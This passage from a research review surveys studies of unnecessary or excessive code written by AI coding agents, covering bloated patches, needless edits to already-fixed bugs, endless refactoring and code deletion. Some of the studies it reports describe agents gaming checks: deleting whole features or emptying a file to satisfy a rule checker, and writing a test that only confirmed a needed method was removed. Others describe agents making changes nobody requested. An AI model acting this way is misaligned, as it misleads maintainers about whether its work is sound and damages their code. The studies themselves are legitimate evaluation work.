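| makes the tests fail, or loses behaviour that the developer's version has | 0.925 | 0.970 |
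| makes the tests fail, or changes any behaviour that the probes detect | 0.978 | 0.970 |

By the middle standard, 12 of the 18 models do worse than developers and none does better. Among patches with at least two blocks of code, agents trail developers by 11 percentage points.

But that standard inherently favours developers. A developer's block that changes behaviour automatically matches the developer's version, whereas an agent's block has to match someone else's choice. Of the probed blocks that the tests had marked as unneeded, the check reclassified 84% of the developers' as needed and only 35% of the agents'. The most lenient standard puts agents slightly ahead again, but it is little use for judging restraint, because it counts an unrequested feature as needed if it does anything.

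The probes are more useful for showing what the agents' surplus code does. Of 3,559 blocks that the tests didn't require, 89% changed how the program behaved, for instance by raising or suppressing an error on an unusual input. In 36% of cases the developer's version behaved the same way, so the agent probably did something worthwhile that nobody tested. In 45% the developer's version behaved as if the block were absent, which suggests a change that nobody asked for. Only 11% of the blocks had no detectable effect, so a reviewer can't safely skim past this code as harmless.

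Agents and developers seem to leave similar amounts of code that the tests don't require, but the agents' extra code appears to do something the developer chose not to do more often. A model wrote the probes, which adds some uncertainty. A second model wrote probes for 388 of the blocks, and these showed that 81% changed behaviour, compared with 89% for the first model's probes.

### Longer tasks and success rates

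Most SWE-bench Verified tasks need only a modest change, while DeepSWE tasks require the agent to build whole features, with patches that contain about six times as many blocks. Code makes up 58% of the extra edits on DeepSWE and tests make up 26%. On SWE-bench Verified, code makes up only 21%. Necessity precision on DeepSWE falls to 0.797 for agents and 0.785 for developers. No model was significantly better than the developers, and two were worse. Goel and colleagues treat these results as an upper limit on unneeded code because the results are based only on the task tests.

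On SWE-bench Verified, a model's success rate is almost unrelated to how much unneeded code it leaves. The rank correlation between success and necessity precision is -0.10, where 0 means no relation and -1 means the rankings are exactly reversed. On DeepSWE the correlation is -0.59, so models that solved more tasks also tended to leave more code that the tests didn't need. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50% of the tasks with a necessity precision of 0.866, while Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 68% with 0.730.

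The correlation weakens only to -0.52 when models are compared on the same tasks, so harder tasks seem to explain only part of why the stronger models write bulkier patches. The more successful models may also handle more situations than the tests check, but the test results can't show when that is thoroughness and when it is excess.

Models don't seem to need the extra code to succeed. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 solved 66% of the DeepSWE tasks with a necessity precision of 0.822, and Claude Opus 5 solved 65% with 0.808. The comparison also covers only 17 models, several of them closely related, so the correlation could easily look different with another selection.

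### Why the two studies seem to conflict

Zhu and colleagues compare a model's repair with the smallest change known to work, while Goel and colleagues compare agents with developers, who don't write minimal patches either. A model can easily change more than it has to and still leave no more unneeded code than a developer would.

The unit of measurement matters at least as much. Excess edit distance counts every token, while necessity precision scores each block as a whole. If GPT-5.4's 60 new lines formed one continuous block that included the fix, undoing the block would bring back the bug, the test would fail, and the patch would get a perfect necessity precision of 1. If the same lines formed three blocks and only one contained the fix, the score would be 1/3. Goel and colleagues' method therefore tends to miss rewrites of whole functions, which were among the most common forms of large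 excess in Zhu and colleagues' data.

Code that depends on other code causes a similar problem. Suppose an agent writes an unnecessary helper function and one line that calls it. Deleting only the helper crashes the program, so the helper appears to be needed. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that removing blocks one at a time can mislead in such cases.

Unlike the comparison with a known repair, their method works on real projects with many files, and it doesn't penalize an agent for a different solution that takes a larger edit, as long as the tests need each part of it. Excess edit distance needs a planted bug, which limits it to small repairs. It also can't measure unneeded code in a new feature, because nobody knows what the smallest correct version would look like.

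The conditions also differed. Zhu and colleagues asked for a corrected function in a single reply, which makes it easy for a model to rewrite everything while copying the code out. Goel and colleagues' agents could search the project, run tests and replace individual lines. The two studies also have no models in common, and most of those in the November study are newer, so some of the difference could be real improvement. Running both measurements on the same models would help to settle this.

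The evidence so far suggests that models often change more than a small repair requires, and that current agents working on real projects write about as much unneeded code as the developers they are compared with. Unlike excess edit distance, necessity precision also hasn't been checked against human judgment. Goel and colleagues prepared 80 blocks for people to label as required or excessive but have not yet collected the labels.

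### Patch size and the causes of bloat

Many claims that agents write bloated code are based only on comparisons of size. The largest such comparison, *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026), covers 28 systems that had published results on SWE-bench Verified by November 2025. Every system's successful patches were larger on average than the developers' patches. The median system changed 122% more lines, and its patches added 44% more cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through a program.

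Such averages can mean little because they include test files and scripts. One system's patches were on average more than 150 times as large as the developers', but 320 of its 341 successful patches also contained tests or scripts for reproducing the bug. The four systems with the largest patches were also the four that included such files most often. Luo and colleagues magnify the effect of these files by calculating a ratio for each task and then taking the mean, so a 100-line script submitted with a one-line fix counts as a hundredfold increase. Still, the added complexity suggests that these files don't account for all of the extra code.

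Size is also a poor guide to which code is unneeded. Goel and colleagues tested how well their "unneeded" label identifies code in places the developer never touched. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the label scored 0.72 and block size scored 0.48. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 0.86 lines for each line the developer wrote and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 0.84, but more of GPT-6.1 Sol's code was unneeded.

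The position paper *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares patch sizes more fairly, using only successful patches and excluding tests, newly created files and anything not written in Python. The agents' patches were still longer than the developers' on average, and for every model more than 15% of them were over one and a half times as long. Newer models tended to write longer patches, but patch length had little relation to how many tasks a model solved. These results are compatible with the later study's finding that the median model wrote slightly less code than developers, because a minority of very long patches can raise an average.

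Wang and colleagues then asked two models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, why the longer patches were longer. The judges could give several reasons for each patch:

| Cause | Share of the longer patches |
|---|---|
| Wordy code, such as needless intermediate variables | about 60% |
| Changes beyond what the task asked for | 50–65% |
| Excessive defensive code | 20–30% |
| Excessive comments and documentation | 20–30% |
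| Over-engineering, such as needless layers of abstraction | about 10% |

Only wordy code and excessive comments are mainly matters of style. Going beyond the task is a fuller failure of restraint, and the judges found it in at least half of the longer patches. Defensive code is less prominent here than in the repairs Zhu and colleagues classified, but those repairs were an extreme group, and the researchers' category was broader. The true rate of over-engineering may be above 10%, because removing new files from the patches would also remove any unnecessary modules an agent had created.

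The instructions to the judges weaken these results. They described the developer's patch as "the minimal, optimal solution" and required judges to choose at least one reason from a list of faults. A judge could not answer that the extra lines handled a case the developer had overlooked. The shares reasonably describe what longer patches contain, but they can't show how much of the extra code a maintainer would want removed.

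## Making no change and declining features

Excess edit distance and necessity precision both apply to tasks that need some change. Some tasks need no change, because the bug is already gone or the requested feature would duplicate something the product already has. An agent can write very short patches and still handle these cases badly. It has to check whether the request's premise is true before working out how small a change should be.

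Training an agent to write small patches doesn't teach it to check whether the code needs changing at all. Suppose a developer gives an agent 1 point for passing the tests and subtracts 0.01 for each line it changes. A three-line fix scores 0.97 and a 60-line fix scores 0.40, so the agent learns to keep its fixes short. If every training task contains a real bug, an empty patch always fails the tests and scores 0, so the agent never sees a case where making no change is best. Adding tasks where the code already works would help only if the size penalty stays, because with a reward for passing tests alone, an empty patch and a harmless but pointless edit would both score 1.

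### Bugs that someone had already fixed

Out-of-date bug reports are common in real projects. Gloaguen and colleagues cite a 2013 estimate that duplicates can account for up to 49% of all reports. To test how agents handle out-of-date reports, they built a benchmark called FixedBench. They picked 200 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified, applied the developers' own fix to each project, and gave agents the original bug report. The correct response was to leave the program alone, though agents could add tests, comments or documentation without penalty. Agents could also run the test suite and read the project's history, where the latest entry was the fix.

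The five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B) made needless changes to working code in 35% to 65% of cases. Gloaguen and colleagues call this tendency action bias.

The instructions made a large difference. The researchers tried four versions on two of the models and recorded how often each model correctly abstained, meaning that it submitted no change to the code:

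| Instructions | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| "Please edit the codebase to address the following task", then the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| The report, then: reproduce the issue, fix it and verify the fix | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| The report, then: reproduce the issue; if it isn't present, say so and change nothing; otherwise fix it | 80.5% | 88.5% |

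Asking the agents to reproduce the bug did not help by itself, and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. The improvement came from telling them they could report the bug as absent and stop. This didn't make them too passive on ordinary tasks. When the original bug was still there, Sonnet fixed 70% to 73% of the tasks under all four versions, and GPT-5.4 mini did slightly better with the last version than with the bare report.

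Agents abstained somewhat more often when they had better evidence that the bug was gone. When the project already contained a test for the fixed bug, abstention with only the bug report rose to 72.7% for Sonnet and 70.0% for GPT-5.4 mini. When the researchers deleted the project's history and left the agents to install the software themselves, abstention fell to 50.0% and 52.5%. Even then, the last set of instructions raised the rates to 72.9% and 85.0%.

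Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort through four levels barely increased abstention, from 61.5% to 65.8%. The same model had scored 60.5% at the highest level in the main experiment, so this 4.3-point rise is smaller than the 5.3-point difference between two runs at the same setting.

### Editing after finding nothing wrong

An agent might edit code whose bug is already fixed because it doesn't notice the fix, or because it notices and edits anyway. Gloaguen and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to label the records of Sonnet's runs and checked for both. On the bare report, Sonnet recognised the existing fix in 91% of the runs where it left the code alone and in 26% of the runs where it made a needless edit. Failing to notice the fix therefore explains most of the needless edits, but not all.

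When told to reproduce the bug and repair it, Sonnet noticed the existing fix in 79.5% of runs and abstained in 65.5%. When it also had permission to stop, it noticed the fix in 81.0% of runs and abstained in 80.5%. Sonnet noticed the fix about equally often under both instructions, but with permission to stop, it more often treated a report of "nothing to fix" as a finished job.

In 87% of the runs with needless edits, Sonnet fixed a similar problem that the report hadn't mentioned. In 47%, it made a change that didn't affect the program's behaviour. GPT-5.4 put runs in this second category more often than human readers did, so the 47% is probably too high. Some of the fixes to similar problems may have been real improvements, but FixedBench counts them all as failures. Even so, a maintainer who had sent in a stale report might prefer to hear about the other problem before receiving a patch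 for it.

A false premise can also come from a project's own file of standing instructions for agents, which many projects keep and which can fall out of date. In experiments reported in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), OpenAI's Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match such a file in 20 of 80 runs. Half of those runs removed at least 198 lines, and the project's original tests failed after 17 of the 20. Claude Code never rewrote existing code under the same conditions, and Codex stopped doing so once the researchers added one sentence to make agents follow the code.

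### Bugs that someone had only partly fixed

An agent that always abstained would get a perfect score on the fixed bugs, so Gloaguen and colleagues built a companion test from 150 tasks that did require a change. In each task, a weak model, GPT-5 nano, had tried to fix the bug and failed, and the researchers left its failed repair in the code.

A well-calibrated agent would abstain often on fully fixed bugs and rarely on partly fixed ones. If an agent ignored the code and abstained at random, its two rates would be about equal. The difference between them is a rough measure of judgement:

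| Model and instructions | Abstained, bug fully fixed | Abstained, bug partly fixed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, report alone | 65.0% | 70.7% | −5.7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, told it may stop | 80.5% | 81.3% | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, report alone | 60.5% | 77.3% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, told it may stop | 88.5% | 93.6% | −5.1 |

Neither model was more likely to edit the broken code than the working code under either set of instructions. Giving the models permission to stop made them more likely to leave both kinds of code unchanged.

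The partly fixed tasks were harder than average, because GPT-5 nano had failed all of them. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, since Sonnet solved 27% of the same tasks and GPT-5.4 mini solved 24% when the faulty repair was absent. With the repair in place and only the report to work from, they solved 9% and 5%. Permission to stop reduced these rates to 6% and 3%.

Since the agents fixed untouched bugs about equally often under all the instructions, they seem to go wrong mainly when the code contains something that looks like a fix. Suppose someone reports that a function crashes on blank input, and an earlier repair handles empty text but not text made up of spaces. An agent that finds the repair in the project's history and tries one empty string will see no crash and stop. To abstain correctly, it has to work out everything the report covers and try the cases the repair might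 have missed, which takes more work than editing or stopping straight away.

This suggests that a training set would need a mix of untouched, partly fixed and fully fixed bugs. A model that always edited or never edited would then not score well, while one that checked what still needed fixing would do better. Gloaguen and colleagues argue that training should reward verification, but they leave open how to reduce unnecessary edits without causing models to miss necessary ones, or the reverse.

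### Ten requests to refactor the same code

Refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, has no clear end point, unlike a bug report, so a user can always ask for more. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) tested how long agents would keep changing code when asked. They used 50 short Java versions of textbook algorithms and 10 highly graded student projects. A language model played a developer who asked for refactoring ten times in a row and never said what to change or why. Across five models and 60 programs, the agents left the code unchanged in 454 of 3,000 turns, or about 15%.

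Claude Opus 4.8 stopped soonest, first leaving an algorithm unchanged on turn 3.2 on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took about five turns. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 usually kept editing until the last turn or close to it. On the student projects, both Claude models took about seven turns.

By the first stop, the changes to an algorithm added up to 8 times its original length for Sonnet and 31 times for GPT-5.4. These totals count every line added, deleted or altered on every turn, so a line the agent rewrote five times counts five times. On the much longer student projects, the totals ranged from about half to nine-tenths of the original length.

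Jiang and colleagues chose code they already considered clean, but standard scores for complexity and maintainability problems still improved sharply after the first round of edits. The scores then levelled off, and the classes became steadily more dependent on one another throughout. One clean-up was therefore reasonable, but the later turns brought little benefit and mostly made the programs bigger. Over ten turns, Opus added 42 classes and methods to the average algorithm and deleted about seven. GPT-5.4 removed 13 of its own additions per algorithm. The researchers didn't test whether the programs still worked afterwards.

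Some agents resumed editing after judging that the code could stay as it was. After its first unchanged turn on an algorithm, Opus made changes totaling 6.7 times the program's original length, compared with 1.4 times for Sonnet and 0.4 times for GPT-5.5. This comparison is biased against Opus, which stopped early and so had more turns left in which to resume editing. GPT-5.4 scored zero only because it never stopped before the end.

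The behaviour persisted when the set-up changed. GPT-5.5 kept editing at every level of reasoning effort, and at higher levels it undid and redid more of its own work. Agents edited more before first stopping when a simulated expert gave them concrete directions, which is less surprising because the directions gave them a reason to edit. Agents also kept editing on five large open-source projects, including Elasticsearch and Spring Boot, where there is much more to improve and continued editing is harder to fault.

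### Whether a persistent user is owed the edit

A developer who asks for refactoring ten times evidently wants refactoring, and the code is theirs. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to maximizing users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. Askell and Carlsmith discuss a closer case, in which a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with. Claude can voice its concerns, but it should then try to fix the bug the user's way. By that standard, an edit on the sixth turn isn't automatically a failure, and Jiang and colleagues seem too strict in expecting a good agent to stop by the second.

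The objection also weakens one of their most striking results. They searched the agents' messages for phrases such as "the code is already well-refactored" and found that, on the student projects, Opus edited the code in 72% of the turns that contained one. They treat this as the agent acting against its own judgement. But an agent that says no more changes are needed, then makes them because the user asked again, is doing roughly what Askell and Carlsmith recommend. An agent that finishes an edit and then describes the code as clean isn't contradicting itself either.

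The detector can't separate these cases. Its reported accuracy implies that it flagged about 600 turns and that the agent had edited the code in about 170 of them. Jiang and colleagues count these 170 turns as errors when assessing the detector and as contradictions when assessing the agents. Someone would have to read the messages to find out which they are. The finding that agents resumed editing after an unchanged turn is more reliable, because it depends only on the code.

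Respecting a user's autonomy doesn't always justify compliance, though. Askell and Carlsmith also warn against obsequiousness and distinguish helpfulness from "naive instruction-following". The simulated developer had no particular outcome in mind, so the most respectful response was to ask for one. Agents did this in 275 of the 454 turns in which they made no change. The simulated developer could not answer and kept asking for more refactoring, whereas a real one would probably have named a goal or dropped the request. When a user keeps asking without naming a goal, an agent should say that further changes are bringing little benefit, after which it is defensible to continue.

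None of this affects the FixedBench result. Someone who reports a bug wants it fixed, and in FixedBench the bug was already fixed before the agent started. FixedBench is therefore better evidence of action bias than the refactoring study, which mainly shows that an agent's decision to stop is easy to overturn.

Part of the reason may be sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with a user at the expense of accuracy. In *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026), models looked for signs of poor design in code, and hints from the user reversed up to 72% of their verdicts although the code stayed the same. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models give way more often when they have more turns and chances to revise. Under pressure toward a false answer, these extra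 opportunities lowered accuracy by an average of 6.3 percentage points. Neither experiment concerned unnecessary edits, but an agent whose opinion of the code shifts with the user's hints is unlikely to hold out through ten requests.

### What "You aren't gonna need it" covers

An agent given a feature request has to judge whether the feature is worth having, which no test can settle. The rule against building things early, "You aren't gonna need it", helps with part of the problem. Beck traces it to a colleague, Chet Hendrickson, who wanted to build a more complicated version of something because he thought the simple one would be inadequate in three weeks. Beck answered every argument with "You aren't gonna need it" until Hendrickson gave up and walked away.

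The rule matters most in small decisions that never appear in a project plan. Fowler describes writing a tool that highlights whatever part of a line matches a search pattern. He thought he might one day want a pattern to match more text than it highlights, and he knew how to support that, but he left it out until he had a use for it. When developers he mentors want to build something early, he asks them to imagine the work of adding it later. Often they find that waiting would add little work. A coding agent could apply the same test, since it can read the code and estimate how much work the change would take later.

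This rule is about timing. It gives an agent good grounds to leave out options that nobody requested and to question a feature that the user wants only in case it becomes useful, but not to refuse something the user needs today. Beck was surprised to find, in a conversation with a model, that it didn't understand the rule, but this single anecdote doesn't show how models behave when somebody asks them to build something.

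### Whether models decline features

There is little direct evidence on whether AI systems can learn when to make no change or decline a feature. Benchmarks for feature work mostly measure whether an agent can build what the task describes. *FeatureArc* (2026), for example, takes successive stages of a feature from the histories of real projects and has the agent extend its own code at each stage. The original developers built every stage, so questioning one could lower an agent's score but not raise it.

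The closest test of product judgement comes from a small case study. In *User-Guided Evolution*, Dong, Tinnes and colleagues (2026) modified the email program Mailspring so that users could ask an agent, running on GPT-6.1 Sol, to change their own copy. Mailspring's maintainers had publicly declined eight of the requests, three because the program's architecture ruled them out and five because the feature was redundant, not worth the trouble or contrary to how they wanted the program to work.

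The agent declined the three architectural requests for the same reasons as the maintainers. Of the other five, it declined two on technical grounds that the maintainers hadn't raised, and accepted three. It ran out of time on one of those. For another, it deleted 11 lines and added two to stop the dark theme from inverting the colours of images. The third was a button to check for new mail, which the maintainers had called redundant because the program receives messages as they arrive. The agent built it anyway, and it worked but had no visible effect.

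Dong and colleagues conclude that agents lack product judgement. The study's design partly explains this finding, because the agent could decline a request only for being harmful, outside the purpose of an email program, or impossible within its permissions, and nobody asked it whether a feature was worth having. A maintainer also decides for every user, whereas this agent was changing one person's copy, and the fix to the dark theme looks like a good outcome for that person. The study shows that an agent can miss an obvious redundancy, but five relevant requests with one attempt at each are too few to estimate how often this happens.

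The agent was better at judging feasibility. The most popular request on Mailspring's forum was to turn off the grouping of messages into conversations. The agent declined because the grouping is built into a part of the program the agent wasn't allowed to change, and altering only the display would have left the feature incomplete.

### Requests that grow a little at a time

Feasibility is harder to judge when a request grows in stages. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in conversations with a simulated user. In 79 of the scenarios, the request gradually outgrew the user's limits, and the model had to decline, shrink or redirect it. In one, a beginner wants a spreadsheet to track inventory, then asks for barcode scanning, a link to the shop's payment system, live updates across several locations, automatic supplier orders and demand forecasts. Finally, the beginner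 asks for a timeline to build everything within a couple of months. A good answer explains that this has become a large software project and that the timeline is unrealistic.

The models gave an acceptable answer in 25% of these scenarios on average, from 10% for Qwen3.6-27B to 44% for Kimi K3. The scenarios also covered travel, household planning and events, among other subjects, so the problem isn't confined to software. Forgetting doesn't seem to be the cause, because the same models passed 87% to 96% of the scenarios that tested whether they could track changing details. In the spreadsheet conversation, one model acknowledged how complex the project had become and still produced a plan that would take months.

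When the researchers put all the facts and the final question into a single message, models were more likely to notice the mismatch and object. Each small agreement apparently makes a model more likely to agree again. Reminders to keep track of the conversation, summaries of it, and a chance to revise the answer helped some models, but none raised the overall pass rate by more than 0.6%.

These figures come from a stress test and don't show how often models fail in everyday use. A language model wrote the scenarios and the pass criteria, and human reviewers fully accepted 87 of the 100 they checked. Pushing back was the right answer in all 79 scenarios, and none involved a project that grows for good reasons.

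### Unrequested features and insistent users

Agents sometimes add features that nobody asked for, as they did in some of the worst repairs that Zhu and colleagues collected. In conversation, a model can suggest a feature without building it, which takes much less of the user's effort. *Exploring Creativity in Human-Human-LLM Collaborative Software Design* (2026) describes designers working in pairs with a language model. The model offered one pair an architecture that mixed components from two rival cloud providers, and it led another pair back to a discussion of user accounts that they had already settled. It also suggested letting users of an app about bike parks share their reviews and favourite parks, which one designer liked. The designers dismissed one new idea as "feature creep", and they sometimes dismissed the model's suggestions in the same way. The researchers counted some of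 these dismissals as missed opportunities, so a model with good taste should still suggest some additions.

It is even less clear how models respond when a user insists. None of these studies tests whether a model that has raised a sound objection to a feature changes its assessment when the user persists without a new argument. The experiments on refactoring and sycophancy suggest that many models would. A useful test would distinguish models that build the feature but maintain their objection from those that start calling the feature a good idea.

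### A refusal that leaves the decision with the user

Suppose a user asks an agent to add a button to Mailspring that checks for new mail. The agent reads the code and finds that messages already arrive automatically. Instead of adding a redundant button, a better answer would explain this to the user and say that the button would usually have nothing to fetch. The agent would also ask whether messages have been arriving late, since that would be a fault worth repairing, and offer to add the button if the user still wants it. It would change nothing until the user replies.

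The user might reply that mail stops arriving whenever the laptop wakes from sleep. The request was then a workaround for a bug, and the agent should repair the connection. Or the user might just like to press a button and be sure, which is a good enough reason in their own copy of the program. The agent should then add a plain button that runs the existing check, without a timer or separate settings for each account. It has already explained why the button is redundant and doesn't need to argue the point again.

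## Deleting and consolidating existing code

An agent that declines a feature keeps unneeded code out of a project, but most projects already contain some. Removing old code safely takes more investigation than adding new code beside it, and the usual tests give an agent little reason to remove it.

### What an agent has to find out first

If the company with the expenses application asks an agent to remove the old export on the settings screen, the agent first has to make sure that nothing else in the project uses it. Searching for the function's name finds ordinary calls, but it can miss calls made through a configuration file or by assembling the name from pieces of text as the program runs. Specialised tools do well on the simpler cases. *DCE-LLM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a small model to locate suspect lines and a larger one to judge them. It scored above 94% on unused and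 unreachable code, on a measure that penalises both missed dead code and false alarms.

The agent then has to rule out users outside the project. The nightly script that fetches the export may be on the accountant's computer, and the maintainers of a published library have never seen most of the programs that call it. The agent can check usage logs for such users, or ask. Large companies automated some of this work before coding agents existed. *Identification and Optimization of Redundant Code Using Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 2023 paper from Meta on automatically deleting millions of lines of code.

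Before deleting code, the agent should find out why somebody wrote it. A strange check for blank rows may exist because one bank's files contain them. The project's history often records the reason. If the bank has since corrected its files, the agent can delete the check. If the agent can't find a reason, that is only weak evidence that there was none.

Whether to merge duplicates depends on whether the copies should change together. If two exports list the same columns, a new currency field belongs in both, so a shared list makes sense. But suppose one function rounds totals for the screen and an identical one rounds them for a tax return. When the tax authority changes its rule, only the tax function should change, so the two should stay separate.

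### Why keeping code is the safer bet

A wrong deletion can break a test, while a redundant addition usually passes. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that an old branch of a function is dead, and the tests would fail if it deleted the branch wrongly. If the agent deletes the branch, the tests have a 95% chance of passing. If it keeps the branch and adds a condition that routes the reported case around it, the tests pass either way. If training rewards only passing tests, the agent does better by keeping the branch unless it is certain the branch is dead.

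Agents' patches fit this incentive. Ebrahimi and colleagues examined 197 SWE-bench Verified tasks in which the developer deleted code and all five systems they compared passed the tests. On an average task, the systems kept 28% to 35% of the code that the developer had deleted. They had usually found the right file, so poor searching explains only part of this. In a larger set of passing patches, 29% bypassed the logic that the developer had removed.

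To measure how often patches pass the tests without removing the old code, the researchers took 34 tasks in which deletion made up at least a quarter of the developer's patch and added a check that fails if the code targeted for deletion remains. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, passed the original tests in 63% of attempts but passed both the tests and the check in only 42%. The check requires the deletion the developer chose, but a patch that keeps the old code may also be sound, so the 21-point difference is an upper limit on the share of attempts that wrongly kept it.

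Agents readily delete code when that is the easiest way to pass. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents had to repair pull requests that broke a project's rules, with 125 runs for each model and set-up. Working alone, Claude Sonnet cleared the violation by removing the whole feature in 31 runs. With an automatic checker that reported rule violations but ignored deletions, it still removed the feature in 29. Claude Fable removed the feature in 17 runs with the same checker, and in none once the checker also reported deletions. One agent emptied a file instead of deleting it, which the checker didn't cover.

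These results suggest that agents have no fixed aversion to deleting, and that their behavior depends largely on what the check measures. Training on deletions alone could therefore make a model delete too much. Ebrahimi and colleagues saw signs of this when they added about 12,800 deletion examples to a small model's training data. On CanItDelete, their benchmark of 200 deletion-only edits, the model's success rate rose from 6.5% to 13.7%. The share of tasks where it left required deletions undone fell from 80% to 67%, but the share where it deleted too much rose from 11% to 17%.

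OpenAI's models show a similar shift in failures on the same benchmark. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol, incomplete deletions fell from 114 to 20, while faulty edits after a complete deletion rose from 14 to 32. The newer model is much better overall, but most of its remaining failures come from continuing to edit when it should have stopped.

### Clearing old code from whole projects

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested in *RepoClean* whether agents could find obsolete code themselves, whereas CanItDelete supplies the file and asks for a deletion. They took the current versions of 34 Python projects, restored code that the developers had deleted, and kept the cases where this made a previously passing test file fail. On average, each of the 200 resulting tasks requires the agent to remove about 257 lines across 16 files without damaging the current code.

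GPT-6 Astra did best. It deleted 76% of the obsolete lines on average but got every test file to pass in only 23% of tasks. Agents more often failed by missing some of the old code or removing something the project still needed than by deleting nothing, which happened in only 2% of the failed runs across seven models. In the 113 tasks where some test files passed at the start, agents made at least one of those files fail in 115 of 791 runs. Kimi K3, for example, deleted a method that current code still called, then wrote a passing test that checked only that the method was gone.

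The wording of the request strongly affected how much obsolete code the models deleted. On a subset of 40 tasks, the researchers replaced the request to clean up old code with a general request to repair the program. GPT-6.1 Sol then deleted 37% of the obsolete lines, down from about 70%, but still solved 15% of the tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash deleted less than half as much as before and solved half as many tasks, though that was a drop from only eight to four.

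The obsolete code in these tasks causes failures, which gives agents a reason to remove it. Most dead code in real projects does no visible harm, so agents would probably leave more of it behind. The researchers also removed each project's history, so agents couldn't look up why anyone had written the code. A one-hour limit cut off many runs of the slower models, although all of GPT-6 Astra's failed runs produced a finished patch.

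Deleting code in practice often takes judgement as well as detection. *Towards Automatically Pruning Logging Code with Coding Agents* (2026) tests agents on 387 cases in which developers removed code that records what a program is doing. Codex with GPT-5.6 Luna was the most precise, but only 57% of its removals matched the developers', and it missed at least one of theirs in 54% of tasks. OpenHands with DeepSeek V4 Flash found 67% of the developers' removals but made extra ones in 62% of tasks. Developers can reasonably disagree about which log messages to keep, so these figures measure agreement with the original developers' choices more than error.

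### When merging makes code shorter

A simple count shows when merging duplicates shortens a program. Suppose *n* copies of a routine each take *L* tokens. One shared function takes *L* tokens plus *h* for its heading, and each place that held a copy now needs a call of *c* tokens. If the copies differ in *k* ways, each difference adds *b* tokens to the function, for a parameter and a branch, and *a* tokens to every call. Merging then saves

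$$S = nL - \left[L + h + kb + n(c + ka)\right]$$

With a 60-token routine, a 10-token heading, 8-token calls, and differences that each cost 13 tokens in the function and 2 in every call, the results are:

| Copies | Differences | Tokens before | Tokens after | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 240 | 102 | 138 |
| 4 | 2 | 240 | 144 | 96 |
| 2 | 0 | 120 | 86 | 34 |
| 2 | 2 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
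| 2 | 3 | 120 | 137 | −17 |

Merging four copies of a routine is worthwhile even if they differ in two ways. Merging two copies with two differences saves nothing and replaces two plain routines with one that has extra branches. A function with only one caller always makes the program longer, by 18 tokens in this example, but naming a step can still make the code easier to follow.

Counting tokens would favour code so compressed that nobody could read it. Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, therefore used minimum description length, which measures how predictable a language model finds the code. For a shared library *B* and rewritten programs *P₁*, *P₂* and so on, the score to minimise is

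$$\ell = -\log p(B) - \sum_i \log p(P_i \mid B)$$

Familiar code gets a lower description-length score than cryptic code of the same length, and a library lowers a program's score if it makes the program easier to predict. The researchers rejected any rewrite that passed fewer tests than the original. Four of them compared 19 pairs of rewrites without seeing the scores, and their preferences matched description length better than token count or complexity. This is encouraging but very little evidence.

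The Librarian method generates several rewrites and keeps the one with the best score. On collections of 30 short competition programs, it reduced description length by 47% and raised the share of tests passed by about six percentage points, to 91%. Even so, 38% of the functions it put into the shared libraries had only one caller.

Ordinary coding agents did much worse on larger programs. The researchers asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, running models from early 2025, to merge the common parts of several related projects. In all 12 collections with reported results, description length grew to between 1.2 and 9.1 times the original. Claude Code sometimes wrote a shared library, imported it, and then wrote the same functions again instead of calling them.

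### Duplication as projects grow

Duplicate code has little time to build up in a single task. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models extend their own programs through 36 problems with 196 stages in total. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files, then adds other languages, structural patterns and automatic fixes. The specifications describe only what the program must do, so the design is up to the agent. If it wrote everything for Python at the start, it must later build on that code or rewrite it.

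The researchers tracked two scores between 0 and 1. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. For erosion, they multiply each function's cyclomatic complexity by the square root of its length, then calculate how much of the total lies in functions with a complexity above 10. They computed the same scores for 473 Python projects on GitHub:

| | Agents | GitHub projects |
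|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

In one problem, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The function handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, and the model never moved the shared logic into a helper function. Verbosity fell from 0.50 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.32 for GPT-5.5, but rose from 0.43 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.48 for Claude Opus 4.7.

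The comparison with human code is rough. Mature projects differ from small programs an agent has just written, and the researchers drew some of the wasteful patterns on their list from agent-written code, which biases the comparison against agents. The growth in verbosity over time is harder to dismiss. Duplication rose by 96% over the course of a problem, while the density of wasteful patterns hardly changed, so the agents became more verbose mainly by repeating code.

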